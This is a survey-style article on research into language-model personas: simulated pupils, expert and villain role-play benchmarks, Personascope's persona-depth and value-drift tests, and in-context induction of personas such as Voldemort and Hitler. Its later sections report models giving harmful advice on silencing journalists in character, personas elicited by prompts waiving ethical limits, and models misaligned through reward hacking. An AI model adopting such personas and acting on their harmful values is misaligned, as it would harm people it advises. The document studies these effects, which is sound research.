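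### Predicting a pupil instead of playing one

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, have the model predict what a particular pupil will do next instead of acting like a weak pupil. This makes the model's knowledge useful, because it needs the correct solution to judge where the pupil will depart from it. To act like a weak pupil, the model would have to suppress that solution.

Their system works in four steps:

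1. It summarises the pupil's earlier answers and adds a matching invented persona, which supplies background such as confidence and study habits.
2. It predicts how this pupil will handle the current question, including any likely error.
3. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the reply, such as one sentence with one mistake at a stated step.
4. The model writes the reply, and a check sends it back if it breaks the limits.

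In one example, a pupil had answered 80 per cent of 30 earlier questions correctly but only 43 per cent of the word problems. The new question described a walk of 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and a return at 15, and asked for the average speed. The system predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The correct answer is 12, because the 600 metres takes 50 minutes. The real pupil did get the question wrong. The system's underlying model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 12 under all three role-play prompts tested.

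To compare whole groups, they ranked the real pupils by accuracy, ranked the simulated ones in the same way, and averaged the gap between pupils of equal rank. This is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁ = (1/S) Σ |a₍ₖ₎ − â₍ₖ₎|

where S is the number of pupils and a₍ₖ₎ and â₍ₖ₎ are the k-th lowest real and simulated accuracies. A distance of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

| Test | Real pupils' average accuracy | Distance, best role-play prompt | Distance, HACHIMI-II | Reduction |
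|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-grade maths | 83.1% | 0.327 | 0.039 | 8.4 times |
| Eedi maths questions | 57.4% | 0.119 | 0.046 | 2.6 times |
| Brazilian school-leaving exam, science | 39.4% | 0.409 | 0.169 | 2.4 times |

Leakage is clearest on the Brazilian exam. The weakest third of real students got 22 per cent of the questions right, but simulations of them using role-play prompts got 78 to 83 per cent. Simulations using HACHIMI-II got 15 per cent, which is too low but much closer.

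The biggest reduction, on the Chinese questions, has less to do with leakage. The role-played pupils scored about 50 per cent there, far below the real ones. Jiang and colleagues count this as leakage too, because the model, not the pupil, set the level, but applying the term to pupils who knew too little stretches its meaning.

HACHIMI-II is also much better at matching a group than at predicting single answers. It correctly predicted whether the real pupil would get a question right on 75.2 per cent of the Chinese questions, 60.6 per cent of the Eedi questions and 63.0 per cent of the Brazilian ones. A rule that always predicted the more common result would have scored 83.1, 57.4 and 60.6 per cent. Such a rule would be useless for simulating a class, though, because every pupil would be the same.

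The researchers also had the system predict pupils' turns in real tutoring conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On turns where the real pupil made a mistake, the role-play methods produced replies with no mistake 82 to 93 per cent of the time. HACHIMI-II matched the type, stage and cause of 31.5 per cent of the real mistakes in one set of conversations and 56.5 per cent in the other. But in the second set, only about a third of its mistakes came on turns where the real pupil had made one, so it made too many.

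Most of the benefit came from the second step, in which the model predicts how the student will handle the question. Without that step, average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38.4 to 80.2 per cent, even though the system still described the student in the third person. In one set of tutoring conversations, removing the step reduced the share of real mistakes that the system reproduced from 31.5 to 9.9 per cent, although it improved agreement on whether each turn was right, wrong or not mathematical, because most turns contain no mistake.

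Jiang and colleagues did not test a role-play prompt that included the same predicted error. "You will average the two speeds" might work nearly as well as "this pupil will average the two speeds". They also predicted each tutoring turn from the real conversation up to that point, so it is unknown whether their simulated pupil would stay consistent in a conversation built on its own earlier replies.

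### Changing what the model knows

Another way to get closer to real learners is to train on their records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a separate simulator for each of 60 people learning chess, English writing or maths, by training a model first on many learners' records and then on that person's own. The chess simulators chose the move the player had made 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 with a role-play prompt.

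They also measured how often a simulator moved to the recommended answer after a tutor's guidance. In chess the rate was 91 per cent, against 72 per cent for GPT-5.4. This measure counts every correction as a success, whether or not the real player would have understood the advice, so a simulator that solved the problem itself would score well. Do and colleagues would count some of these corrections as failures.

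Unlearning goes further and is meant to remove knowledge from the model's weights. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained Mistral 7B to prefer plausible wrong answers to some questions while keeping its answers to others. The original model answered about 85 per cent of the test questions correctly. This fell to about 75 per cent when the researchers used a tenth of the questions in the selected topics for unlearning, and to below 50 per cent when they used four tenths.

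The researchers trained the weakened model further on an automated coach's explanations of its mistakes. Before the coaching, the model claimed that a Python command for linking two errors was meant to hide one of them for security, but afterward it explained the command correctly. It recovered only part of its lost accuracy, especially after heavier unlearning.

Unlearning is attractive for lessons in which a human student teaches a simulated one, because the simulated student has something to learn. But it offers less control over the mistakes. Song and colleagues could choose which topics the model should do badly on, but a teacher may need a simulated student with one particular wrong idea about fractions. Their results are good evidence that unlearning lowers accuracy on chosen topics. Their abstract also claims that it produces more novice-like answers than prompting alone, but they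 leave that comparison to future work, so their results don't yet show that unlearning works better than a detailed prompt.

### Telling a model it is an expert

A prompt can't add knowledge any more than it can remove it. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) gave six models personas such as "a world-class expert in Physics" and tested them on difficult academic questions, with 25 attempts at each. On 198 graduate-level science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. On 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry, five of the six models showed no significant gain. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose gains included 8.9 percentage points with the engineering persona.

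Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, but unevenly. On the science questions, the layperson, young child and toddler personas all lowered o4-mini's accuracy, while only the toddler had a significant effect on GPT-4o. The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. A real toddler could only guess at graduate chemistry, so a convincing toddler persona should reduce every model's accuracy to chance. None of these prompts explained how a toddler would reason about the question, which may be why the results were erratic.

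An expert persona can reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 71.6 per cent to 68.0 per cent with their shortest expert persona and to 66.3 per cent with their longest. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted when told to be a maths expert.

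They suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. That may be right, but some of the loss probably has a simpler cause. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4 to 46.3 per cent overall, and from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent on social science, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The model may therefore have stopped answering in the format that the scoring required. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion parameters in the main comparison), so the larger drop shouldn't be expected from every chatbot.

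The same personas improved scores for writing and for extracting information from text, where format and tone affect the result. Describing the model as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. Expert personas can also lead a model to withhold answers. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from the wrong field, it declined to answer an average of 10.56 times in 25 attempts at each question, usually saying that it lacked the expertise.

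## Villains and other characters that safety training discourages

A convincing villain lies, schemes and puts himself first, so a model playing one has to write what post-training discourages, even when the character is plainly fictional. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 versions of that year's leading models could play villains.

### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

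Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, takes its characters and scenes from an existing collection based on well-known novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each character on a four-level scale:

1. Moral paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have personal faults or use questionable methods.
3. Egoists put their own interests first and may manipulate people without wishing them harm.
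4. Villains set out to hurt others or cause chaos, like the boy king Joffrey in the *Game of Thrones* novels.

Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the 54,591 portrayals in the full collection, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 200 characters per level. The prompt described the model as an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and a description of the scene, and had it continue the conversation.

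A model judge then listed the places where the portrayal departed from the profile and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer parts, which offer more chances to slip. A character who speaks six times, with one fault rated 3 and another rated 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

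### Selfishness is the hardest step

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three quarters of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. That drop of 0.43 is consistent across models but modest, since one extra minor fault lowers a score by at least 0.5.

Yi and colleagues suggest that training towards helpfulness suppresses self-serving behaviour in general. If safety training mainly blocked dangerous content, the largest drop should have come at the last step, from egoists to villains, because an egoist need not do anything dangerous. Changing the prompt's point of view made little difference to the pattern. Letting models reason first did not help either, as villains averaged 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

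In a scene where a scheming queen tries to charm her way into the tower of an equally suspicious king, Claude Opus 4.1 made the characters hostile but not cunning. It wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points.

To find out which traits drew the highest penalties, Yi and colleagues averaged the penalties of all characters who had a given trait. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) had the highest averages, which they take as a sign of conflict with safety training.

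Loyalty doesn't fit that explanation, because no developer trains a model to avoid it. Loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43 and loyal villains 3.74, compared with 3.39 for manipulative villains and 3.33 for cruel ones. Every character has several traits, so the penalty for one trait also reflects the others, and the differences between traits are small.

### Whether safety training is the cause

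Yi and colleagues' main evidence for blaming safety training is that models' rankings at playing villains differ from their rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Anthropic's Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained, were near the top of Arena but came between 10th and 16th of the 18 models at playing villains. GLM-4.6 was 10th on Arena and first at playing villains.

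A low villain score can also mean that a model is a weak actor in every part. It is more informative to compare each model's villains with its own paragons. These are the scores without reasoning for the seven models that the researchers tested in both modes:

| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
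| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the largest drop, but Grok 4 Fast's is almost as large, even though xAI is not known for caution. With reasoning switched on, Grok's drop (0.75) falls between those of Opus (0.67) and Sonnet (0.81), so Claude is not a special case on this measure. The researchers had no independent measure of how much safety training each model received.

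All the models do worse with villains, and all of them had safety training, so that training could be the cause. But villains could also be difficult for other reasons. A schemer, for instance, needs hidden motives and a plan, and villains may be rarer in the text that models learn from.

A better test compares one model before and after a stage of training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* with OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, about half from films and television and half invented, and put them in three-character scenes of 18 turns. They counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its characters were. GPT-4o scored each scene for fidelity to the profiles, human-like behaviour and story quality, and the overall score is the average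 of the three.

| Stage of training | Fidelity, moral scenes | Fidelity, immoral scenes | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| Then preferred and rejected answers | 16.7 | 7.0 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 15.2 | 7.6 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

Training on preferred and rejected answers nearly halved fidelity in the immoral scenes and slightly raised it in the moral ones. This is much stronger evidence than the ranking, because nothing else about the model changed. It supports the prediction that later training, rather than pretraining, softens villains.

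This result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because training on the preferred answers also rewards helpfulness and good manners, and the immoral scenes already had a lower overall score before this stage. The earliest version had already learned to imitate an assistant, so finding out how much of that first gap comes from pretraining would require testing a base model. Jun and colleagues did not test one, and they followed only one family of models through its training.

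Their other experiments support part of the explanation. Invented characters gave much the same results as famous ones, so the models' memory of particular villains was not the main problem. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the moral profiles as immoral ones, Qwen3 235B's overall score fell from 38.1 to 15.9. Rewriting the immoral profiles as moral ones raised it only from 29.7 to 33.1. The model scored far lower on the rewritten villains than on the original ones, so the rewriting probably introduced another difficulty, such as motives that no longer fitted the rest of the character.

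The models also seem able to play villains better than they usually do. Jun and colleagues compared a model's next-word predictions given a character's full profile with those given a version without the immoral parts, then strengthened the difference. Without further training, this raised fidelity in immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3 8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. A separate safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.7 per cent of the characters' lines. A firmer instruction to stay in character raised Qwen3 8B's overall score for immoral scenes only from 18.9 to 19.7 and lowered its score for moral scenes.

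Some of these gaps could come from the judge, GPT-4o, being biased against wicked characters. It gave the strengthened villains higher fidelity scores, which suggests that bias doesn't explain everything. A small group of human raters also scored immoral scenes lower than moral ones, though only one person rated each scene.

### What Personascope measures

A user can tell a model to be Voldemort, the murderous wizard of the *Harry Potter* books, and then ask it for practical advice. This differs from asking for a scene in a novel because the villain's values might affect what the model tells a real person. Berczi, Kim and colleagues designed the Personascope tests to measure this and released them in June 2026 as a work in progress.

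Personascope has 30 items, each with one or more questions and a scoring rule. GPT-4.1 judges the answers, and an item's score is the share of repeated attempts in which the answer falls into the category of interest. Some items count toward two summary scores, both between 0 and 1.

Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona. It has five components:

- how often the model identifies itself as the persona
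- how often it avoids describing itself as an AI
- how rarely it acknowledges that it is playing a part
- whether it keeps the identity under pressure, for example when told to step out of character and say which language model it is
- whether the persona takes priority over the assistant role.

Value drift measures how far the persona changes what the model is willing to do. Its six components are the loss of refusals to harmful requests, engagement with them in character, giving way during a nine-turn conversation, harmful or callous answers to each of two sets of questions about values, and claims to knowledge that the character could not have. To test the last component, the model is made to write Python code in character and is then asked what it really knows about the language. One model fine-tuned to play Voldemort insisted that he must have mastered Python on his travels.

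The other items include personality questionnaires and questions about whether the model thinks someone is testing it. The researchers record these answers but leave them out of both scores.

### The same Voldemort, produced in four ways

Berczi and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Voldemort with 32 in-context examples, with a short system prompt, and with two kinds of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning makes the persona the model's default. Gated fine-tuning teaches the model to adopt it only when the prompt contains a particular pair of tags.

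| Method | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions said they were Voldemort, so a test based only on the model's name would have rated them as nearly identical. The researchers then asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version with in-context examples dropped the persona and refused like an ordinary assistant. The other three offered ways to suppress criticism, and the one with the system prompt did so in Voldemort's grand manner.

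One answer is not enough either. The gated version gave harmful advice about the journalists, but its value drift over all the questions was as low as the refusing version's. Without the tags, its depth was close to zero.

The system prompt had a stronger effect than the researchers expected, so they tested other wordings. The original and three paraphrases, which all told the model to role-play or stay in character, produced depths between 0.91 and 0.99 and value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. A prompt that gave only the character's name still produced a depth of 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. The name was enough to make the model claim the character's identity, but most of the change in its behavior came from telling it to answer as the character would.

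This makes "value drift" a slightly misleading name. The model may be following an instruction to give Voldemort's answers, without any change in what it would otherwise favour. The advice would be just as harmful to someone who acted on it, but knowing why the model gave it helps predict what the model will do when the instruction doesn't clearly apply.

### A change in preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a prompt can change more than a model's voice. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B a choice between two tasks and calculated a preference score for each task from its choices. They then trained a probe to predict the default assistant's scores from the model's internal activity.

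The researchers then compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. For each task, they supplied a response that carried it out and applied the probe to the model's activity after the model had read the response. For the default assistant, the probe's scores were 4.52 points higher on average for the harmless tasks. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the scores were 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones.

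A similar probe that had access only to the meaning of the text still rated the harmless tasks higher under the evil persona, so the reversal probably reflects how Gemma evaluates the tasks as that persona, not just evil-sounding words in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues also found that strengthening the activity could make the model choose tasks that contradicted its persona instructions, which would be odd if the probe had detected only obedience to the prompt.

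The evil persona's preferences were mostly unrelated to the assistant's and only slightly opposed to them, with a correlation of −0.15. The probe's predictions for the evil persona were weak, with a correlation of 0.24. The experiment is good evidence that a villain prompt can affect the processes that influence the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the prompt replaces one complete set of values with another.

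### Claude resists Curie as well as Voldemort

The same system prompt affected models very differently. As Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B had a persona-adoption depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.35. Claude identified itself as Voldemort 43% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 95% of the time. Claude rarely refused the questions about identity, but it often answered them as the usual assistant. In-context examples barely affected Claude.

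Berczi and colleagues think Claude resists probably because Anthropic's training for character and safety suppresses other personas. That is plausible, but the resistance is not specific to villains. In their tests, Claude also adopted the personas of Stalin, Darth Vader and the physicist Marie Curie only shallowly, and an aversion to evil can't explain the result for Curie. Perhaps Claude has learned to be open about being an AI whichever character it plays.

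The depth score penalises that openness. A model that plays Voldemort well but admits to being an AI when asked directly scores lower than one that keeps insisting it is a wizard, even though the first model is better for many purposes.

This may also explain why Claude stands out much less in Moral RolePlay, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 for villains and ChatGPT's GPT-4o scored 2.65. That study's prompt presents the task as acting, and the scene doesn't require the model to say what it really is. But the two studies used different Claude models, and three models from three companies are too few to isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

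### Deep personas with almost no value drift

A Marie Curie persona served as a control to test whether adopting any persona at all makes a model behave worse. The models that accepted the persona adopted it deeply, but their value drift was near zero.

The researchers found the same pattern with Spiral, a persona that an online essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes in GPT-4o. A short text in Spiral's distinctive style, which is full of symbols, can draw the model into the persona. The persona's depth was 0.81 with the short text alone and 0.93 when a system prompt also supplied biographical details. With the text alone, the model still refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 for good conduct on the two sets of value questions.

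One model took on the menacing identity of another persona, Thor, but did not behave accordingly. Thor first appeared in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, in models that had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. Berczi and colleagues elicited it again in one of those models with a prompt that waived ethical limits. The model gave its name as Thor in all eight attempts, but the persona's depth was only 0.51, and the model refused all 40 harmful requests.

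A persona can therefore change a model's identity and style without making it more harmful. The Curie persona may still change the model's values in other ways. Five of the six components of value drift measure safety refusals or harmful attitudes, so the score would hardly change if the model became more devoted to science or less interested in money when it spoke as Curie.

No persona in the study combined low depth with high value drift. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model's conduct doesn't change unless it adopts the identity. The test's design may partly explain the result, because every setup was meant to produce a persona and some components of value drift count only answers given in character.

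### How reliable the scores are

Most Personascope results come from eight samples per item, so one different answer moves an item's score by 0.125. The results for the four versions of Voldemort are more reliable, with 32 samples each. The margins of error don't account for differences between training runs or prompt wordings.

GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout and also one of the models tested. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four versions of Voldemort, no depth score changed by more than 0.01. Value drift for the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This check is reassuring, but it covered only one persona in one model.

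The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. When the researchers told the gated Voldemort to step out of character and describe itself, it scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. A Voldemort's tendency to justify impossible knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55 after a similar change. The published scores rightly use the open versions, but such large changes suggest that another reasonable set of questions could produce quite different numbers. The gap between Claude and Llama would probably remain with different questions, but small differences between methods might not.

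The Voldemort persona set by the system prompt refused a request about dangerous chemicals in its third turn, then gave advice on suppressing the press in its ninth. This may not show that a long conversation wears down the model's refusals, because the second request was also less dangerous than the first.

### Does fine-tuning go deeper than prompting?

Berczi and colleagues posted their results on LessWrong, where a reader objected to the claim that a short system prompt can produce a deeper persona than fine-tuning. The reader cited *Open Character Training* as evidence that fine-tuned personas hold up much better under adversarial prompts, and asked whether larger models are simply better at following system prompts.

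*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) supports the objection for small models. It gave 11 personas to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most were harmless, such as the sarcastic and poetic personas, but one disguised harmful advice as help. The full training taught each model to answer in character, then trained it on its own reflections about that character.

To test the personas, the researchers added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts. Some instructions told the model to stop role-playing, and others asked it to write in a neutral style or in whatever way felt most like itself. The researchers then used a classifier to try to identify the persona from the answer. When a persona came from a system prompt, the model often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. The fully trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

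In a second test, the untrained model answered the first question as a normal assistant, and the trained model had to continue after "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training and 0.66 to 0.84 after only the first stage. The test compared two amounts of fine-tuning and included no prompted persona, so it isn't direct evidence for or against the reader's point.

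The two studies can both be right. Personascope's system prompts worked on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are much larger than the models Maiya and colleagues used, and its depth score also includes attempts to make the model leave its role. Its fine-tuning may also have been weaker, since the gated version learned from harmless facts tied to a pair of tags, while the full character training used thousands of examples of how the persona answers and thinks about itself.

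They also use different ideas of depth. A prompted model told to answer in the way that feels most like itself has a reason to return to the assistant persona, but a model trained into a new character may have that character as its default and follow the same instruction by staying in it. Maiya and colleagues designed their test to detect this change of default. A prompted model that drops a role on request may just be following the latest instruction.

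Fine-tuning may also produce more believable villains. Maiya and colleagues compare two answers to a woman fed up with her husband. A model that other researchers had misaligned by training it on insecure code openly recommended violence, while their own harmful persona used sympathetic questions to encourage her resentment. One pair of answers from different models is only an illustration, but the second answer has the sort of cunning that Claude lost in the scene with the queen and the king.

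The question about model size is still open. To answer it, researchers would need to give a large model the same villain persona through a system prompt and, separately, through the full character training, then test both versions with the same attempts to break the role. Maiya and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1.

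## Examples and documents placed in the context

A user can give a model a persona without describing it. The context might contain sample answers in the persona's manner, a book that argues for its views, or a document that contradicts something the model learned in training. The model then infers from the text how to answer. Researchers have measured how much text this takes and how much the answers change.

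### Examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues treat every post-training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the same reasoning to examples in the context. For example, the context might show the model agreeing that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants, and then agreeing with several similar statements. An ordinary assistant would reject most of these statements, so each agreement makes it more likely that the speaker is ruthless.

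If nothing but the examples pushes the model towards the persona, their formula is

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where

- c is the persona and c′ is every other way of answering
- x is the context, which contains N examples
- b is the logarithm of the prior odds, meaning how likely the persona was compared with the alternatives before any examples
- γ is the weight of evidence per example
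- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value.

For a persona that post-training discourages, b is a large negative number, and the examples have to outweigh it.

In the simplest case, α = 0, every example counts equally. Suppose the prior odds of the persona are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. After five examples the odds are 32 to 1,000, a probability of about 3 per cent. After ten they are 1,024 to 1,000, or about 50 per cent, and after twenty they are over 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. Most of the change comes between the fifth example and the fifteenth, when the probability rises from 3 to 97 per cent. Someone who tried only five examples might conclude that the model would never adopt the persona.

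Real models respond more gradually because later examples add less evidence. As a model reads more examples of one kind, it gets better at predicting the next one, and an example it could already predict adds little. Earlier studies found that the prediction error on the nth example shrinks roughly in proportion to n⁻ᵅ, so the sum over N examples grows as N¹⁻ᵅ. If α were 0.5 in the illustration, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of examples, and the persona would need about 99 examples instead of ten to reach 50 per cent.

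### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas that assistants rarely adopt by themselves. Three had psychopathic, Machiavellian (manipulative) or narcissistic traits, one was a moral nihilist, and one believed that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer whether it would say them. The persona's answer was "yes" for only half of the statements, so a model could not match it by always agreeing. The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered examples in the context of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability it gave to the persona's answer to a new question.

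They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from the persona. Steering adds a term a·m to the right-hand side of the formula, where m is the strength of the push and a is how strongly the model responds to it. This has the same effect as changing the prior odds. In the earlier illustration, a push that multiplied the odds by eight would replace three examples. In the experiments, as the formula predicts, the model needed fewer examples after a push towards the persona and more after a push away from it. The pattern broke down when the push was very strong, and the model answered at random.

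The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The fit was about equally good for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the largest model needed only a few examples where the small ones often needed many more. The fit was weaker (0.87) for agreeable traits such as openness, which the model already showed without examples.

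These correlations make the formula look a little better than it is. Bigelow and colleagues made each prediction for steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, but they had fitted it to the same persona at other strengths. Nobody has shown that the formula can predict how many examples an untested persona will need. It also fits averages over many runs better than individual runs, and it allows for only two possibilities, the persona or its absence. All the examples also pointed the same way, which is rare in a real conversation.

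"Belief" in this work means the probability that the model assigns to a persona, as inferred from its answers. The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes the same influence as a drive for self-consistency, in which a model acts on whatever persona fits the behaviour already in its context. On either account, examples help only if they carry information about the persona. In the tests of historical prose, GPT-4o sounded no more like writing from 1914 after twenty period passages than after one.

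### Facts about a person nobody names

The examples above show the persona's opinions directly. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead used facts that express no opinion. Its main persona was Adolf Hitler, and the context held questions and answers about matters such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. None of the facts was political, and none identified him on its own. For example, one answer was "I was born in Austria near the German border."

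The researchers then asked five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, 20 times each, in separate conversations. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time with about six facts in the context, and nearly always with 15. The rise followed the curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts.

The model's answers to unrelated questions also changed, including what it would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about gender roles. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, or roughly how acceptable they would be from a well-behaved assistant. The average fell from about 92 to 53, and the post gives a lower figure, 20 to 30, for Llama with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 claimed the identity almost as readily but scored 70 to 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with Hitler's views, Llama's average fell less,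 from 91 to 74.

In one control, the researchers mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put tags around only the biographical facts. Llama then spoke as Hitler almost every time a new question had the tags and stayed much closer to the assistant persona when it did not. When the researchers tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed. The model had therefore learned from the context which format went with which speaker, and the tags had no special effect of their own.

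The second control used lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names, which have no person behind them, and produced essentially no persona even with 90 examples. Evidently the facts have to point to someone the model already knows from pretraining, however many questions and answers it is given. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the effect depends on fame. Given 32 facts that didn't name the figure, Llama 3.3 70B claimed the identity 50.4 per cent of the time on average across 15 historical figures, but the rate was 80 to 100 per cent for the more famous figures and zero for the more obscure ones. When a system prompt described the figure, the model claimed the identity every time.

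Fine-tuning on old bird names led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, but placing 90 examples of those names in the context did not. This difference fits poorly with Berczi and colleagues' suggestion that both methods act on one underlying belief about who is speaking. Perhaps 90 examples were too few, or perhaps training on a narrow task changes a model in ways that examples in the context do not.

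In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then placed ordinary assistant answers in its context to counteract the persona. After two passes through the training data, the model claimed to be Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the assistant answers restored 68 per cent of the lost alignment score. After five passes, it claimed the identity 99 per cent of the time, and the same answers restored only 14 per cent. In terms of the formula, more training had moved the prior odds too far for the context to bring them back. At the earlier stages of training, the first four to eight assistant answers made the persona slightly more likely, probably because the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data.

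A follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the test to nine personas and thirteen models. It took 3 to 10 facts for models to adopt a persona's identity more than 50 per cent of the time. Models fully adopted harmless figures while giving almost no harmful answers, but with harmful figures they expressed the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80 per cent of the time. The harmless figures are the most useful control because they show that the drop in alignment comes from who the person is, not from filling the context with biography.

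A reader who tried to reproduce the first study by pasting 15 facts into a single message got a different result. Llama said that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile, and it replied neutrally about gender roles. The reader suspected that the model was following an unstated instruction to play a part. Berczi and colleagues said they had seen such replies too and called the effect of examples "largely role-play". The formula predicts the answers equally well if the model is only guessing what the user wants, so a good fit can't show whether the model is role-playing. Role-play would also be consistent with their Personascope results, in which examples got GPT-4.1 to use Voldemort's name but changed its conduct much less than a system prompt did.

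### Talking and reading

When a model discusses a moral problem or reads a book for a user, text accumulates in its context even though nobody has assigned it a persona. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether this text alone changes the default assistant's views. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task, and then asked for its position again.

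The study measured a model's position by its stated belief, which is its choice between two opposing statements, and by its behaviour, which is the action it takes in a task where the options imply a position. For instance, a model might say it supports veganism and then choose or pass over a vegan restaurant. Most actions were calls to simulated software tools, and GPT-5-mini judged which position each one implied.

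Two of the activities were meant to change the model's position. In a debate, two models from different companies argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model argued with the other for ten rounds to change its position, using an assigned technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In the other two activities, which had no persuasive purpose, the model either read political books and other publications of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online.

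Each cell gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed. The persuasion column is for the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
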